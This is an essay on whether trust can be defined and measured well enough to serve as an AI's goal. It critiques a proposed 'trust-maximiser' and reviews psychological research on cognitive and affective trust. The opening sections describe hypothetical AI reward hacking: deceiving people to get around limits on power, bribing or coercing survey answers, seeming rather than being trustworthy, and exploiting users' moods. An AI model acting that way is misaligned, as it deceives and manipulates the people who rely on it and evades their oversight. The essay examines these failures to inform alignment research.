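# Defining and Measuring Trust as an Objective for AI

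## Trust as a goal for an AI, and the terms needed to discuss it

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects the other to act well. For example, a patient trusts a surgeon when she lets him operate on her. She has a great deal to lose and will be unconscious while he works, but she goes ahead because she thinks he will do the job properly and with her interests in mind. Researchers call the patient the trustor and the surgeon the trustee. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and engineers define and measure trust in ways that do not fully agree.

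The disagreement becomes a practical problem when somebody proposes building a machine whose goal is to win trust. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, and much of the difficulty is in writing down a goal that stays harmless when a very capable system pursues it. Karl von Wendt and Jan developed one candidate through the AI Safety Camp, a programme for team research projects on AI safety, and their write-up appeared on 25 February 2022. Von Wendt is a German novelist who also writes about the risks of AI. Jan, who signs by first name only, is a doctoral student in computational neuroscience.

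### The trust-maximiser

The two proposers imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its goal would be to "maximize the total expected trust in it by human adults", and they called such a system a trust-maximizer.

"Total" means that trust is added up over time as well as across people. The proposers explained it as the area under a curve that plots trust year by year, so trust that lasts a decade counts for far more than the same trust held for a month. A designer can reduce the weight of distant years with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward. "Expected" means that the AI weighs each possible future by its probability, since it cannot know the future. The proposers wanted "human adults" to include only clear-minded people who can make informed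 decisions, free of drugs and psychological pressure.

The proposers chose trust as the goal because they worried about deception. More power will usually help an advanced AI reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. People will want to limit its power, and they are fairly easy to fool, so lying to them will often be the easiest way around the limits. Such an AI values human trust only as a means, and no longer needs it after getting what it wanted. If trust is itself the goal, losing it is always a loss, and the proposers thought that honesty might then serve the AI better than deception over a long enough period.

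They also thought a designer would not have to write out people's values. People tend to trust what benefits them and respects their values, so the AI would have to discover those values to avoid losing trust. They expected it to have reasons to keep people alive, settle conflicts between them and act against disinformation, since more people living in a more trusting society could give it more trust. No experiment or formal model supports these expectations, which also depend on people giving and withdrawing trust for good reasons. If people can just as easily come to trust something that harms them, the AI could not learn their values by seeking their trust.

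The proposers did not claim that a trust-maximiser would be safe, and they said they were not trying to solve the problem of defining and measuring trust. They knew that psychologists separate trust based on judgements of competence from trust based on feeling cared for, and that surveys and observed behaviour often give different results. They still hoped for a solution because economists and companies already work with trust, for instance when they build brands. This is a weak reason for hope, because a company that tracks trust in its brand only needs a figure good enough to guide an advertising budget, and no highly intelligent system is constantly trying to raise that figure. A reader objected that the interesting part of alignment is defining trust so that an AI cannot game it, and that the proposers had assumed this part away. They agreed and said they had no solution.

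### Reward functions, proxies and reward hacking

The way designers give an AI a goal helps explain why gaming is such a worry. A reward function is the rule that assigns the number an AI is meant to maximise. In training, developers use this number to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A system that plans ahead picks the course of action with the highest expected score.

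Trust cannot be measured directly, so someone has to choose a proxy, which is something countable that stands in for it, such as answers to a questionnaire. A proxy can improve while the thing it stands for does not. Suppose a hotel owner wants her guests to be comfortable and pays the manager a bonus based on the average guest rating. The manager first repairs the boiler and improves the breakfast, and both comfort and ratings go up. Later he finds that it costs less to offer a free drink for a five-star review and to send the review form only to guests who left in a good mood. Ratings go up again, but guests are no more comfortable than before.

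Researchers call the AI version of this reward hacking, in which a system raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. This can happen without malice or misunderstanding. The ratings may have been quite a good guide to comfort until the owner attached a bonus to them, which gave someone a reason to look for cases where ratings and comfort diverge. A more capable optimiser finds more of these cases. A proxy that tracks the aim well across the ordinary range can therefore stop tracking it at the extremely high values a maximiser tries to reach.

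The trust-maximiser's proposers recognised that this applied to their own proposal. If surveys supplied the reward, the AI could bribe or force people to give the desired answers, which they compared to elections under autocrats. They suggested combining several indicators, including how often people interact with the AI and whether they follow its recommendations. They also claimed that trust has a special advantage as a goal, because reward hacking would undermine justified long-term trust, so an honest trust-maximiser would have to avoid it.

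That last claim conflates measured trust with the trust people would have if they knew all the facts. Hacking may well damage the latter, but the AI is rewarded for measured trust, so a hack succeeds whenever the measurement goes up. The claimed advantage exists only if the measure can already distinguish justified trust from other kinds, and nobody had supplied such a measure.

### Three definitions of trust

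A designer who wanted to measure trust would first have to define it. Three definitions recur in research on organisations and on automation.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party "will perform a particular action important to the trustor", and must hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The definition applies only when the trustor perceives the other party as acting and reacting towards her of its own will.

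Denise Rousseau, Sim Sitkin, Ronald Burt and Colin Camerer, in *Not So Different After All* (1998), looked for common ground between the disciplines and defined trust as a state of mind in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because she has "positive expectations" of what someone else intends or will do.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a paper about people who work with machines, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation.

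All three definitions involve vulnerability, but they place trust at different points between thought and action. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. The patient believes that her surgeon has replaced hundreds of hips with few complications, so she feels confident in him, decides to have the operation, and on the day lies down on the table. Lee and See place trust at her feeling of confidence, while Rousseau and her co-authors place it at her decision.

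Now suppose the patient is fully confident in the surgeon but refuses the operation because general anaesthetic terrifies her. She trusts the surgeon in Lee and See's sense but seems not to in Rousseau's, since she does not intend to make herself vulnerable. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people weigh their trust in the other party against the risk they perceive in the situation when deciding whether to take it, so it matters whether she is avoiding the surgeon or the operation. A questionnaire about confidence would indicate that she trusts the surgeon, and a record of who turned up for surgery would indicate that she does not, though both could be accurate.

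The definitions also differ on what can be a trustee. An infusion pump that doses a patient's painkiller overnight easily qualifies under Lee and See's definition, but hardly under Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition, since few patients think a pump has intentions towards them. A conversational AI is a less clear case because some users perceive a will in it and others see a tool. Under the 1995 definition, the same system could therefore be a trustee for some users but not for others. A designer who adopted that definition would have to find out how each person regards the system before counting that person's trust.

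Lee and See define trust in terms of the individual's own goals. By their definition, a patient who wants stronger opioids than she needs will trust a pliable surgeon more than a scrupulous one. An AI rewarded for this kind of trust would have an incentive to be pliable.

None of the three definitions requires the trustor's expectation to be correct. A patient who accepts treatment from an impostor with forged diplomas fully has the willingness, intention and attitude they describe. This is appropriate for studying how people behave, since deceived people do trust. But a reward function that adopted any of these definitions word for word would reward deception as much as honesty, as long as nobody found out.

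### Reliance

The patient also relies on the surgeon, and people often use "trust" and "rely on" interchangeably. To rely on someone or something is to act in a way that depends on their performance, whatever one's attitude towards them. The philosopher Annette Baier, whose paper *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) set the terms of much later discussion, distinguished the two by what happens when things go wrong. A person whose trust is betrayed has been wronged by somebody, while a person whose reliance is disappointed has only been let down by events. Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whose daily habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but not betrayed.

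The same distinction applies in surgery. A patient is unlucky if the lamp over the operating table fails, but she has a different kind of complaint if she learns that the surgeon knew she didn't need a new hip and operated for the fee. Trust, as Baier understood it, involves depending on another's good will, which a lamp doesn't have.

People often rely on someone they do not trust. A man with a burst appendix on an island with only one surgeon will let that surgeon operate, even if he thinks the surgeon is careless and cold. Mayer and colleagues similarly argued that people cooperate with those they do not trust when they have no alternative, or when an outside power will punish misconduct. They also distinguished trust from predictability, using the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict his reaction, so nobody will risk telling him bad news.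 It is also possible to trust someone without relying on them. A patient may be willing to let her surgeon operate, then find that physiotherapy has cured her and she no longer needs the operation.

The trust-maximiser's proposers wanted trust in the fuller sense. When a reader suggested replacing trust with something firmer, such as a record of correct predictions, they answered that a light switch would be trustworthy in that sense, and that they meant the human concept, with its rational and emotional parts. Their examples were a child's trust in her mother and a driver's trust that other cars will follow the traffic rules. The mother can betray the child in Baier's sense. The driver's trust is much closer to reliance, although a driver hit by someone running a red light may also feel betrayed.

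Their behavioural indicators, on the other hand, measure reliance. They record how often people consult an AI and how often they follow its advice, and the man on the island would score high on both with his surgeon. An AI could raise both figures by becoming the only adviser available, without anyone thinking better of it.

Baier's distinction also casts doubt on trust as a goal for AI. If an AI has no good will, then people who feel betrayed by it are mistaken about what it is, and so are people who trust it in the sense that makes betrayal possible. On that view, a trust-maximiser would be trying to spread this mistake. Lee and See's definition avoids the problem because it doesn't require the trustee to have good will, but it therefore includes trust in an infusion pump and comes close to including trust in a light switch.

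### Trustworthiness: ability, benevolence and integrity

When a patient trusts a surgeon, the surgeon's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make that trust deserved. Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts of these qualities, some naming only one and one naming ten, and reduced the qualities to ability, benevolence and integrity. They noted a parallel in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's standing with an audience depends on intelligence, good will and character.

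Ability means skill and competence within a particular domain, so a superb hip surgeon may still give poor advice on diet. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit to himself. The 1995 paper's example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague without being required to and without any outside reward. Integrity means that the trustee holds to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A surgeon who always recommended whatever paid him best would be consistent, but he would lack integrity in this sense because his patients could not accept that principle.

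These qualities can vary separately. A kind and honest surgeon with shaky hands is dangerous. A highly skilled and honest surgeon who doesn't particularly care about a patient may do excellent work, but the patient may still hesitate to tell him that she stopped taking her tablets. The mixed case that Mayer and colleagues found hardest is a manager who treats one favoured employee generously but is dishonest with everybody else. The employee has good reason to feel safe, but also to wonder how long the generosity will last. Mayer and colleagues left open whether the employee will trust the manager. They thought the answer depends partly on his general readiness to trust people, which they called propensity and treated as a stable trait. They also expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when the trustor has only reputation to go on, and benevolence to matter more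 as she sees how the trustee treats her. They based this model on earlier literature and reported no new data, leaving its propositions for others to test.

In the model, trust depends on *perceived* ability, benevolence and integrity, and the real qualities matter only so far as the trustor can see them. Trust can therefore differ from trustworthiness, as when people trust an impostor with forged diplomas or do not trust a fine surgeon whom a rival has slandered. Under this model, an AI with trust as its goal could earn the same reward by becoming more able, benevolent and honest or by only seeming so. It could also raise people's propensity to trust, and the proposers imagined something close to this when they wrote that the AI might foster a general culture of openness. That would take a long time if propensity is as stable as it is in the 1995 model.

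A trust-maximiser is hard to call benevolent, because benevolence excludes treating people well for profit, and a trust-maximiser would treat people well to gain trust, which takes the place of profit for it. Its users might see little day-to-day difference between it and a benevolent system. But those who knew its goal would have reason to doubt its benevolence, as a patient would doubt her surgeon's if she learned that his salary depended on how warmly she rated him.

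### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the trustee's trustworthiness. The idea is central to Lee and See's work on automation. People who trust a machine more than its capabilities warrant use it where they should not, and people who trust it too little do not use it where it would help. Suppose 2% of a surgeon's hip replacements lead to a serious complication. A patient who thinks the operation cannot go wrong trusts him too much, even though he is a good surgeon, and a patient who expects a serious complication in 20% of cases trusts him too little.

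Lee and See added that trust should discriminate, which they described in terms of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust responds to differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular part or function, or to a particular moment, rather than to the whole system at all times. For example, a patient with well-calibrated trust trusts her surgeon to operate on her hip but asks someone else about her diet, and she trusts the surgeon less at the end of a twenty-hour shift.

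A person can be well calibrated while having little or no trust. A patient who sees an incompetent surgeon's record and goes to another hospital is perfectly calibrated. Calibration can also be a matter of luck. If a patient chooses an excellent surgeon because he has grey hair and a deep voice, her level of trust is right but her grounds for it are worthless, and the same reasoning may lead her to a dangerous surgeon next time. Abram Demski, who leads a research stream at the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, is concerned with these grounds when he asks under what conditions humans can justifiably trust AI systems. His question is about when trust is warranted, and it would make sense even if no AI had the goal of being trusted.

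The trust-maximiser's goal has no such condition. Total trust rises even when people come to trust the AI more than its performance justifies. The proposers hoped that an honest system might in time bring people's trust in it close to 100 per cent, but that trust would be calibrated only if the system were also very nearly 100 per cent trustworthy. If the system is less trustworthy than that, a user who trusts it completely adds more to the total than one who judges it correctly. Rewarding calibration instead of trust does not solve the problem, because someone would then have to measure the AI's trustworthiness independently of what people think of it. A useless AI could also get a perfect calibration score if everyone knew it was useless.

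## Cognitive trust and affective trust

Cognitive trust rests on judgements of competence, reliability and track record, as when a patient trusts her surgeon because she has seen his complication rates and knows where he trained. Affective trust rests on emotional bonds and a sense that the other person cares. Another patient might trust her surgeon because he telephoned the night before the operation to ask how she was sleeping. The trust-maximiser's proposers wanted both kinds. A designer who wanted to reward them separately would need some assurance that people really have two kinds of trust, and that a questionnaire can measure them separately.

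### Where the distinction comes from

The sociologists David Lewis and Andrew Weigert set out the distinction in *Trust as a Social Reality* (1985). They argued that people choose whom to trust, in which respects and under what circumstances, based on what they take to be "good reasons". But they thought trust also rests on an emotional bond between people, and they noted the outrage that follows when someone breaks it. Psychologists studying close relationships drew a similar line around the same time. Johnson-George and Swap (1982) measured "reliableness" separately from "emotional trust", and Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) separated "dependability" from "faith", by which they meant a feeling of emotional security.

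McAllister's *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (1995) applied the distinction to colleagues at work. He defined trust between people as the extent to which a person is confident in another's words, actions and decisions, and willing to act on them. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability, and affect-based trust rests on "reciprocated interpersonal care and concern". People with affect-based trust in a colleague believe that the care is mutual, so the difficulty that Baier's account raises for machines applies here too.

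To measure the two kinds of trust, McAllister drew up 48 statements from earlier research and gave his definitions to eleven scholars of organisational behaviour. They sorted the statements by whether they expressed cognition-based trust, affect-based trust, both or neither. He kept 20 unambiguous statements, tested them on business students, and chose the eleven whose answers correlated most strongly. Respondents think of one particular colleague and rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

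Six of the statements measure cognitive trust. Respondents judge, for instance, whether the colleague works "with professionalism and dedication", whether his track record gives any reason to doubt his competence, and whether they can rely on him not to make their job harder through careless work. A couple of these items are about reputation, such as whether other people who deal with the colleague consider him trustworthy. The five affective items include "We have a sharing relationship". Others state that the colleague would want to hear about the respondent's difficulties at work, or that both would feel a loss if a transfer separated them.

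### A test among managers

McAllister recruited his sample through an executive business programme at a university in southern California. Each participating student or graduate brought in two colleagues from other departments, one who was good to work with and one who was less so. The three then answered questions about one another. From the 194 managers and professionals who returned the questionnaire, he assembled 175 pairs, each consisting of a manager who reported how much they trusted a colleague, and that colleague. Someone who knew the work of all three, usually a superior, rated their performance. Almost three-quarters of the participants were men and most had degrees, so he took the results as evidence about people like them.

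The answers fell into the two groups he had predicted, and a statistical model with two kinds of trust fitted them significantly better than one that merged the two. Scores for the two kinds of trust were still strongly correlated, at 0.63.

He had expected managers to have more cognitive trust in colleagues who did their jobs reliably, shared their ethnic background and held higher qualifications, but none of these predicted it. The result for reliability is strange, since cognitive trust is by definition trust in someone's reliability, though the measurement probably explains it. Colleagues rated their own reliability, and their ratings averaged 6.2 out of 7 and varied too little to show much of a relationship with trust. Superiors' ratings of the same colleagues correlated with cognitive trust at 0.40, compared with 0.18 for affective trust. This is some of the better evidence in the study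 that the cognitive items measure competence, because the ratings came from a third person. Even so, the manager and the superior may both have been relying on the colleague's reputation in the company.

McAllister proposed two causes of affective trust. One was help beyond what a colleague's job requires, which a manager cannot easily attribute to duty or self-interest. The other was frequent contact, which gives a manager enough experience of a colleague to judge their motives. Affective trust was associated with frequent contact and with personal help, such as taking time to listen to someone's worries. Practical help, such as sharing a heavy workload, made no measurable difference. If this also holds for machines, an assistant might earn much more affective trust by asking about its user's day than by only doing useful work.

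He also proposed that the two kinds of trust have different effects. He expected managers with cognitive trust in a colleague to check up on that colleague less and take fewer precautions, such as having a backup plan ready. He could not test this because the answers about checking were so nearly the reverse of the answers about cognitive trust that his analysis could not separate them. The overlap is unsurprising because one of the trust items is about whether people would monitor the colleague more closely if they knew more about him.

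Managers with affective trust in a colleague should notice that colleague's needs and go out of their way to help, and those in the sample reported that they did. Cognitive trust seemed to have the opposite effect. Among managers with similar levels of affective trust, those with more cognitive trust in a colleague helped that colleague less. McAllister thought this may be because a capable person needs less help. Opposite effects would be strong evidence for two kinds of trust, but he offered this result only as exploratory, and it is fragile. Cognitive trust correlated positively with both kinds of help, at 0.43 and 0.19. The relationships turned negative only after an adjustment for affective trust, which overlaps heavily with cognitive trust.

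Another problem is that the same manager reported both how much she trusted a colleague and how much she helped him, so a manager in a generous mood could have marked everything high. Some of the questions were also nearly the same. An affective trust item asks whether the colleague would want to listen to her difficulties, and a helping item asks whether she listens to his.

Johnson and Grayson, in *Cognitive and affective trust in service relationships* (2005), found the same division in a survey of 349 customers of a financial advisory firm in the United Kingdom. They examined five possible influences on trust: the adviser's expertise, the performance of the products, the firm's reputation, the customer's satisfaction, and similarity between customer and adviser. They could distinguish cognitive from affective trust statistically, and found that the two shared some causes and that each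 also had its own, though survey answers alone cannot establish causation. In some ways, a client who depends on an adviser's knowledge is more like an AI user than a manager working with a colleague in another department is.

### Which kind comes first

McAllister argued that colleagues need some cognitive trust before affective trust can develop. People want to see that a colleague meets basic standards of reliability before they become emotionally invested in the relationship. Kindness is also hard to interpret without a track record. A new colleague who offers to help with a presentation in his first week may only be trying to make a good impression, whereas the same offer after a year of solid work looks like concern for the other person.

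Two of his findings fit this order, but neither establishes it. Average cognitive trust was higher than average affective trust (5.43 against 4.71), and managers with more cognitive trust in a colleague tended to have more affective trust in that colleague. The averages may differ only because the affective statements are stronger, since it is easier to agree that a colleague is professional than that both parties have made considerable emotional investments in each other. He also measured everything at one time, so managers might equally have come to think well of the work of colleagues they already liked. To test for this, he would have needed a factor that influenced cognitive trust but not affective trust, and he had not found one.

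He thought affective trust would eventually stop depending on cognitive trust. Once a manager has concluded that a colleague cares about her, she may stop questioning that conclusion and explain away his lapses, sometimes before they happen. Her affective trust can then outlast the reasons for it. This would greatly help an AI whose goal is to be trusted, because people who had grown fond of it would lose less trust in it after each mistake.

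Few later studies examine which kind of trust develops first. *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature* (Legood, van der Werff and colleagues, 2022) identified eight papers on how the two kinds influence each other. Several found that cognitive trust predicts affective trust, both between employees and their leaders and between colleagues. But when Olekalns and Smith (2005) questioned business students before and after a simulated negotiation, they found that affective trust formed quickly and influenced how the students saw the negotiation, while cognitive trust built up gradually.

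Legood and colleagues suspected that the order in which cognitive and affective trust develop depends on whether researchers use "affective" to mean a judgement or a feeling. Judging that somebody cares about me takes time, because I need to see how he treats me. But a mood or an emotion can act at once, so a patient may warm to a surgeon who is still introducing himself.

### Trust as a belief and trust as a feeling

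Philosophers disagree about whether trust is a belief. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued, most fully in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), that to trust someone is to believe that he has reason to take one's interests seriously. Usually the reason is that the trustee wants the relationship to continue, though he may also be acting from affection or protecting his reputation. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest" because the trustee's interests come to include the trustor's. On his view, trust belongs in the same category as knowledge and belief, and it always concerns a particular matter, so I may trust a colleague to repay a loan but not to keep a secret.

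Karen Jones argued in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996) that trust is a kind of optimism. The trustor feels hopeful that the other person's good will and competence extend to the matter at hand, and expects the other person to be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on them. Like other emotional attitudes, this optimism affects what the trustor notices and how she interprets it. Legood and colleagues borrow Jones's phrase when they write that emotion can focus a trustor on a "partial field of evidence". Hardin's account implies that new evidence about the trustee should change trust fairly directly, but on Jones's account trust has already influenced how the trustor reads that evidence.

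Both accounts can count a patient as trusting a cold but excellent surgeon. For Hardin, she trusts him if she believes that he has reason to look after her, perhaps because he values his reputation or because a botched operation would bring an inquiry. She does not have to like him. Jones requires more than an expectation that he will do well. If the patient feels confident that the surgeon is conscientious and that her dependence on him will matter to him, she trusts him in Jones's sense too, since good will need not be warm. If she has only worked out that he has every incentive to do the job well, Jones would say that she relies on him without trusting him. A questionnaire that asked only about the surgeon's record could not distinguish between these two patients.

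Hardin's cognitive account and Jones's affective account differ in how they treat trust in a loved but unreliable friend. Suppose he has borrowed a woman's car three times and each time returned it late with an empty tank. Hardin would say that she has reason to trust him to come if she is ill, but no reason to trust him with the car. If she lends it again because she expects better, she has a mistaken belief. Jones can explain how she came to make the mistake. Because she is fond of him, she blames the first late return on traffic, the second on a bad week and the third on his having a lot on his mind.

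Hardin's supporters can answer that people also defend ordinary beliefs against unwelcome evidence, so the excuses do not prove that trust is a feeling. A better example for Jones would be if the patient sincerely believed that her surgeon had every reason to take care of her but still lay awake suspecting him. She does not seem to trust him, although she holds the belief that Hardin requires.

The trust-maximiser proposal uses a child's trust in her mother as an example of its goal, and this is the hardest case for Hardin. A two-year-old who reaches for her mother in a crowded station has no view about her mother's interests. Hardin must say either that she does not trust her mother or that she trusts her in some simpler way, having learnt from experience that her mother comes when she cries. Jones's account of trust as optimism fits the child better, but a newborn is probably too young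 to expect anyone to be moved by the thought of being counted on. The example is also a problem for McAllister's claim that cognitive trust comes first. Small children become attached to a parent well before they can assess anyone's competence, so that order can at most hold for relationships between adults.

If Hardin is right, an AI would have to give people grounds for a belief, and designers could hope to improve trust by improving the evidence people see. If Jones is right about even part of trust, the AI could also gain trust by changing how people read the evidence. People would then be slower to withdraw trust from an AI that harmed them.

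### Whether the affective items measure feeling

Hardin's kind of trust is hard to classify using McAllister's questionnaire. It should count as cognitive because it is a belief. But the belief is about whether someone will look after the trustor, and McAllister classed statements of that sort as affective, such as the statement that the colleague would respond "constructively and caringly" to the respondent's problems.

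Legood and colleagues centre their critique on this mismatch. They take affect to mean emotions and moods, as psychologists generally do, and argue that most of the affective items are not about either. They also point out that Lewis and Weigert counted the expectation that someone will act kindly among the "good reasons" for trust, which makes it cognitive. McAllister used their terms but divided cognitive from affective trust differently. His division affects a great deal of research, since 86 per cent of the 184 studies in their review used all or part of his questionnaire.

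Legood and colleagues tested their suspicion by giving 64 items from five trust questionnaires to 31 experts with doctorates in organisational behaviour or organisational psychology. The experts marked each item as "cognitive", "affective" or "other". For McAllister's cognitive items, 74 per cent of the ratings were "cognitive". For his affective items, only 43 per cent were "affective", 23 per cent were "cognitive" and about 34 per cent were "other", based on the counts for individual items. The paper's text gives 26 per cent for "other", but the three figures would then add up to only 92 per cent.

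The experts' ratings varied widely across the items meant to measure affective trust. Of the 31 experts, 25 rated the item about a sense of loss as affective. Only three gave that rating to the item about talking freely to a colleague who will want to listen, and 21 thought it was neither affective nor cognitive. The most common rating for the item about responding caringly was "cognitive". The experts also tended to rate statements about benevolence as cognitive, including one that the other person is very concerned about the respondent's welfare. Some researchers have used benevolence to measure affective trust, but these ratings give little support for doing so.

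McAllister had also consulted experts, which makes the result less damaging than it looks. His eleven scholars worked from his own definition of affect-based trust, which concerns mutual care, while the 31 experts worked from definitions of affect and cognition taken from research on attitudes. The items may therefore represent McAllister's definition quite well but contain little emotion. In that case the problem is the definition, or perhaps only the name "affect-based trust".

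The expert ratings are too sensitive to small differences in wording. Another questionnaire in the set, by Cummings and Bromiley, contains the statements "I think that this individual tells the truth in negotiations" and "I feel that this individual negotiates with me honestly". Three experts called the "think" statement affective and 17 called the "feel" statement affective, though both express nearly the same opinion. In everyday English, "I feel that" often just means "I think that". Experts can judge what a statement appears to be about, but they cannot tell from it whether an employee is consulting her feelings when she answers.

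Legood and colleagues offered another reading, in which the cognitive items are about the person being trusted and the affective items are about the relationship. The cognitive items cover, in particular, whether the person is competent, careful and well regarded. The affective items cover matters such as whether the respondent and that person can talk, and whether the person would respond well to hearing the respondent's problems. Both sets of answers are mostly judgements, and they would tend to correlate, because the person is half of the relationship and the respondent learns about that person partly through it.

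They wanted researchers to do more than rename the scales. They regarded trust as one thing, a willingness to be vulnerable, which can be based on both thoughts and feelings. Actual feelings would then need their own measure. These include feelings about the trustee and moods with unrelated causes, which experiments have found to affect trust. Someone who has just had good news may trust a stranger more readily without having learnt anything about him. No item in McAllister's questionnaire would detect this effect, and an AI could take advantage of it by learning to ask for trust when people are cheerful.

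### How far the two kinds overlap

Legood and colleagues also pooled the results of 106 studies that had measured both kinds of trust. After a correction for measurement error, cognitive and affective trust correlated at 0.77 when people described their leaders and 0.69 when they described co-workers or teammates. The two kinds also had similar correlations with other variables. Affective and cognitive trust in a leader correlated at 0.25 and 0.22, respectively, with how well employees did their core work, and at 0.69 and 0.70 with the fairness of procedures. They concluded that the two are too similar to treat as distinct bases of trust.

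Even at a correlation of 0.77, the two kinds of trust are not identical, since about 40 per cent of the variation in one is independent of the other. The correlation may be high partly because good managers are often both capable and considerate, and because employees who like their manager may credit her with more skill than she has. Measuring both kinds with one questionnaire on one day will also raise the correlation.

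A model with two kinds of trust fitted the data better than a model with one in two studies of trust in leaders and one of trust in professional contacts. Webber (2008) found that one kind fitted team members' answers better three weeks after their teams formed, but two kinds fitted better five weeks later. She suggested that affective trust becomes distinct only after team members have had a chance to do things for one another. If so, studies of new acquaintances will miss the distinction, and so might studies of people's first weeks with an AI system. All four of the studies that compared the models used McAllister's items or versions of them. They are evidence that the items measure two things, but those could be judgements of the person and judgements of the relationship rather than cognitive and affective trust.

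The similar links to outcomes are weaker evidence than they look. Legood and colleagues treated two correlations as different only if their confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with the data, did not overlap. This rule is strict, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. For voluntary help beyond the job, the estimated correlation was 0.34 for affective trust in a leader (interval 0.27 to 0.41) and 0.23 for cognitive trust (0.17 to 0.30). Even if one treats these estimates as independent, the gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, which most researchers would count as a real difference. The same people supplied both figures, so a proper test would probably be more sensitive.

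This is also the outcome on which McAllister would have expected affective trust to matter more. Team performance, by contrast, correlated more strongly with cognitive trust (a corrected correlation of 0.52) than with affective trust (0.41), although here the intervals overlap too much to support a firm conclusion. The pooled data do not establish whether the two kinds of trust have different or equal effects. Most of this research could not have identified an effect of trust anyway, because 146 of the 184 studies in the wider review measured everything at one time.

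### Varying one kind at a time

A more direct way to test whether cognitive and affective trust have different effects is to change one while holding the other constant. Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues (2024) tried this in three experiments in *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*. They distinguished trust attitudes, which are positive expectations of someone, from trust intentions, which are a willingness to be vulnerable to that person. They treated cognitive and affective trust as attitudes. Following Nicole Gillespie, they divided intentions into reliance, such as letting a colleague handle an important task, and disclosure, such as telling the colleague about a personal problem.

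In the first experiment, 224 Canadian undergraduates imagined leading a project at an architecture firm with help from a junior colleague called Peter. Some read that Peter had graduated with an A average and delivered his work on time, and others that he had a C average and was often late. Separately, some read that they liked Peter and that he really listened, and others read the opposite. They then answered questions about ten situations, such as whether they would let Peter give a presentation for them or tell him that trouble with their partner was affecting their work.

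Peter's competence made the students more willing to rely on him but had no effect on their willingness to tell him about themselves. A good relationship with him increased both. Gill and colleagues were most interested in the mixed cases. Students were about as willing to rely on a competent Peter they disliked (5.56 out of 9) as on an incompetent Peter they liked (5.30). They were less willing to tell the competent Peter about themselves (4.12 versus 5.80), so competence did not make up for the lack of a bond. A second experiment, with 238 students and a colleague called John, had similar results.

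Students may be forgiving of an incompetent colleague who does not exist. For the third experiment, Gill and colleagues therefore had 354 full-time workers in North America write about a real colleague who fitted one of the four descriptions, and then imagine working with that person on a demanding project. These are the average answers, from 1 for completely unwilling to 5 for completely willing:

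| Colleague | Willingness to rely on them | Willingness to disclose to them |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and close | 4.62 | 4.12 |
| Competent but not close | 3.64 | 2.13 |
| Close but not competent | 2.70 | 3.47 |
| Neither | 2.23 | 1.83 |

With real colleagues, closeness no longer made up for incompetence. People preferred to give a task to a capable colleague they were not close to, but to confide in an incompetent friend. Gill and colleagues concluded that affective trust mattered more overall, but that depends on the task. Competence affected reliance on a real colleague well over twice as much as closeness did. Their claim that either kind of trust can substitute for the other, which they based on the student experiments, needs some caution because a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. The data from the first experiment were compatible with anything from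 a slight advantage for the liked colleague to a moderate one for the competent colleague.

Gill and colleagues presented these results as evidence against the view that the two kinds of trust are redundant. The results show that people can hold one without the other and that which one they hold makes a difference. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.29 and 0.37 in the student experiments, partly because the experimenters had varied competence and closeness independently. It was 0.60 when people described colleagues they knew. The two kinds also influenced each other. Students who read that they got on well with Peter rated him as more competent, although they had learned nothing new about his work.

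The experiments do not answer the complaint that affective trust, as researchers measure it, contains little feeling. Their descriptions of a good relationship drew on McAllister's account and included facts about the colleague's conduct, such as whether he listened and gave constructive advice. The experiments then used McAllister's questionnaire to check that the descriptions had worked. All the results in the table are consistent with the person-and-relationship reading.

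One can even accept them and hold that there is only one kind of trust. Hardin thought that trust always concerns a particular matter, and in the model by Mayer and colleagues, ability is specific to a domain. A person may have a single willingness to be vulnerable and look for different qualities depending on what could go wrong. She needs someone who will do the work well if she is handing over a presentation, and someone kind and discreet if she is talking about her marriage.

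Whether the table shows two kinds of trust or one kind with two sets of requirements may make little practical difference to a designer. Either way, an AI rewarded when people delegated tasks to it would gain most from competence, and one rewarded when people confided in it would gain most from seeming close. Designers would have to decide separately how much weight a reward should give to each, because these experiments can't settle that. They measured what people said they would do, and nobody handed over a real presentation or gave away a secret. The reliance questions were also all about work, while the disclosure questions were mostly about private life, so part of the difference between the columns may reflect subject matter.

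## How surveys and trust games measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it in surveys, or with trust games, in which they give people money and watch whether they entrust it to someone else. Surveys are cheap enough to run across whole countries. In trust games, participants can lose real money by choosing carelessly or trying to look good. Both methods also measure things other than trust, so a designer who used either measure as a reward for an AI would be rewarding those things too.

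### The generalised trust question

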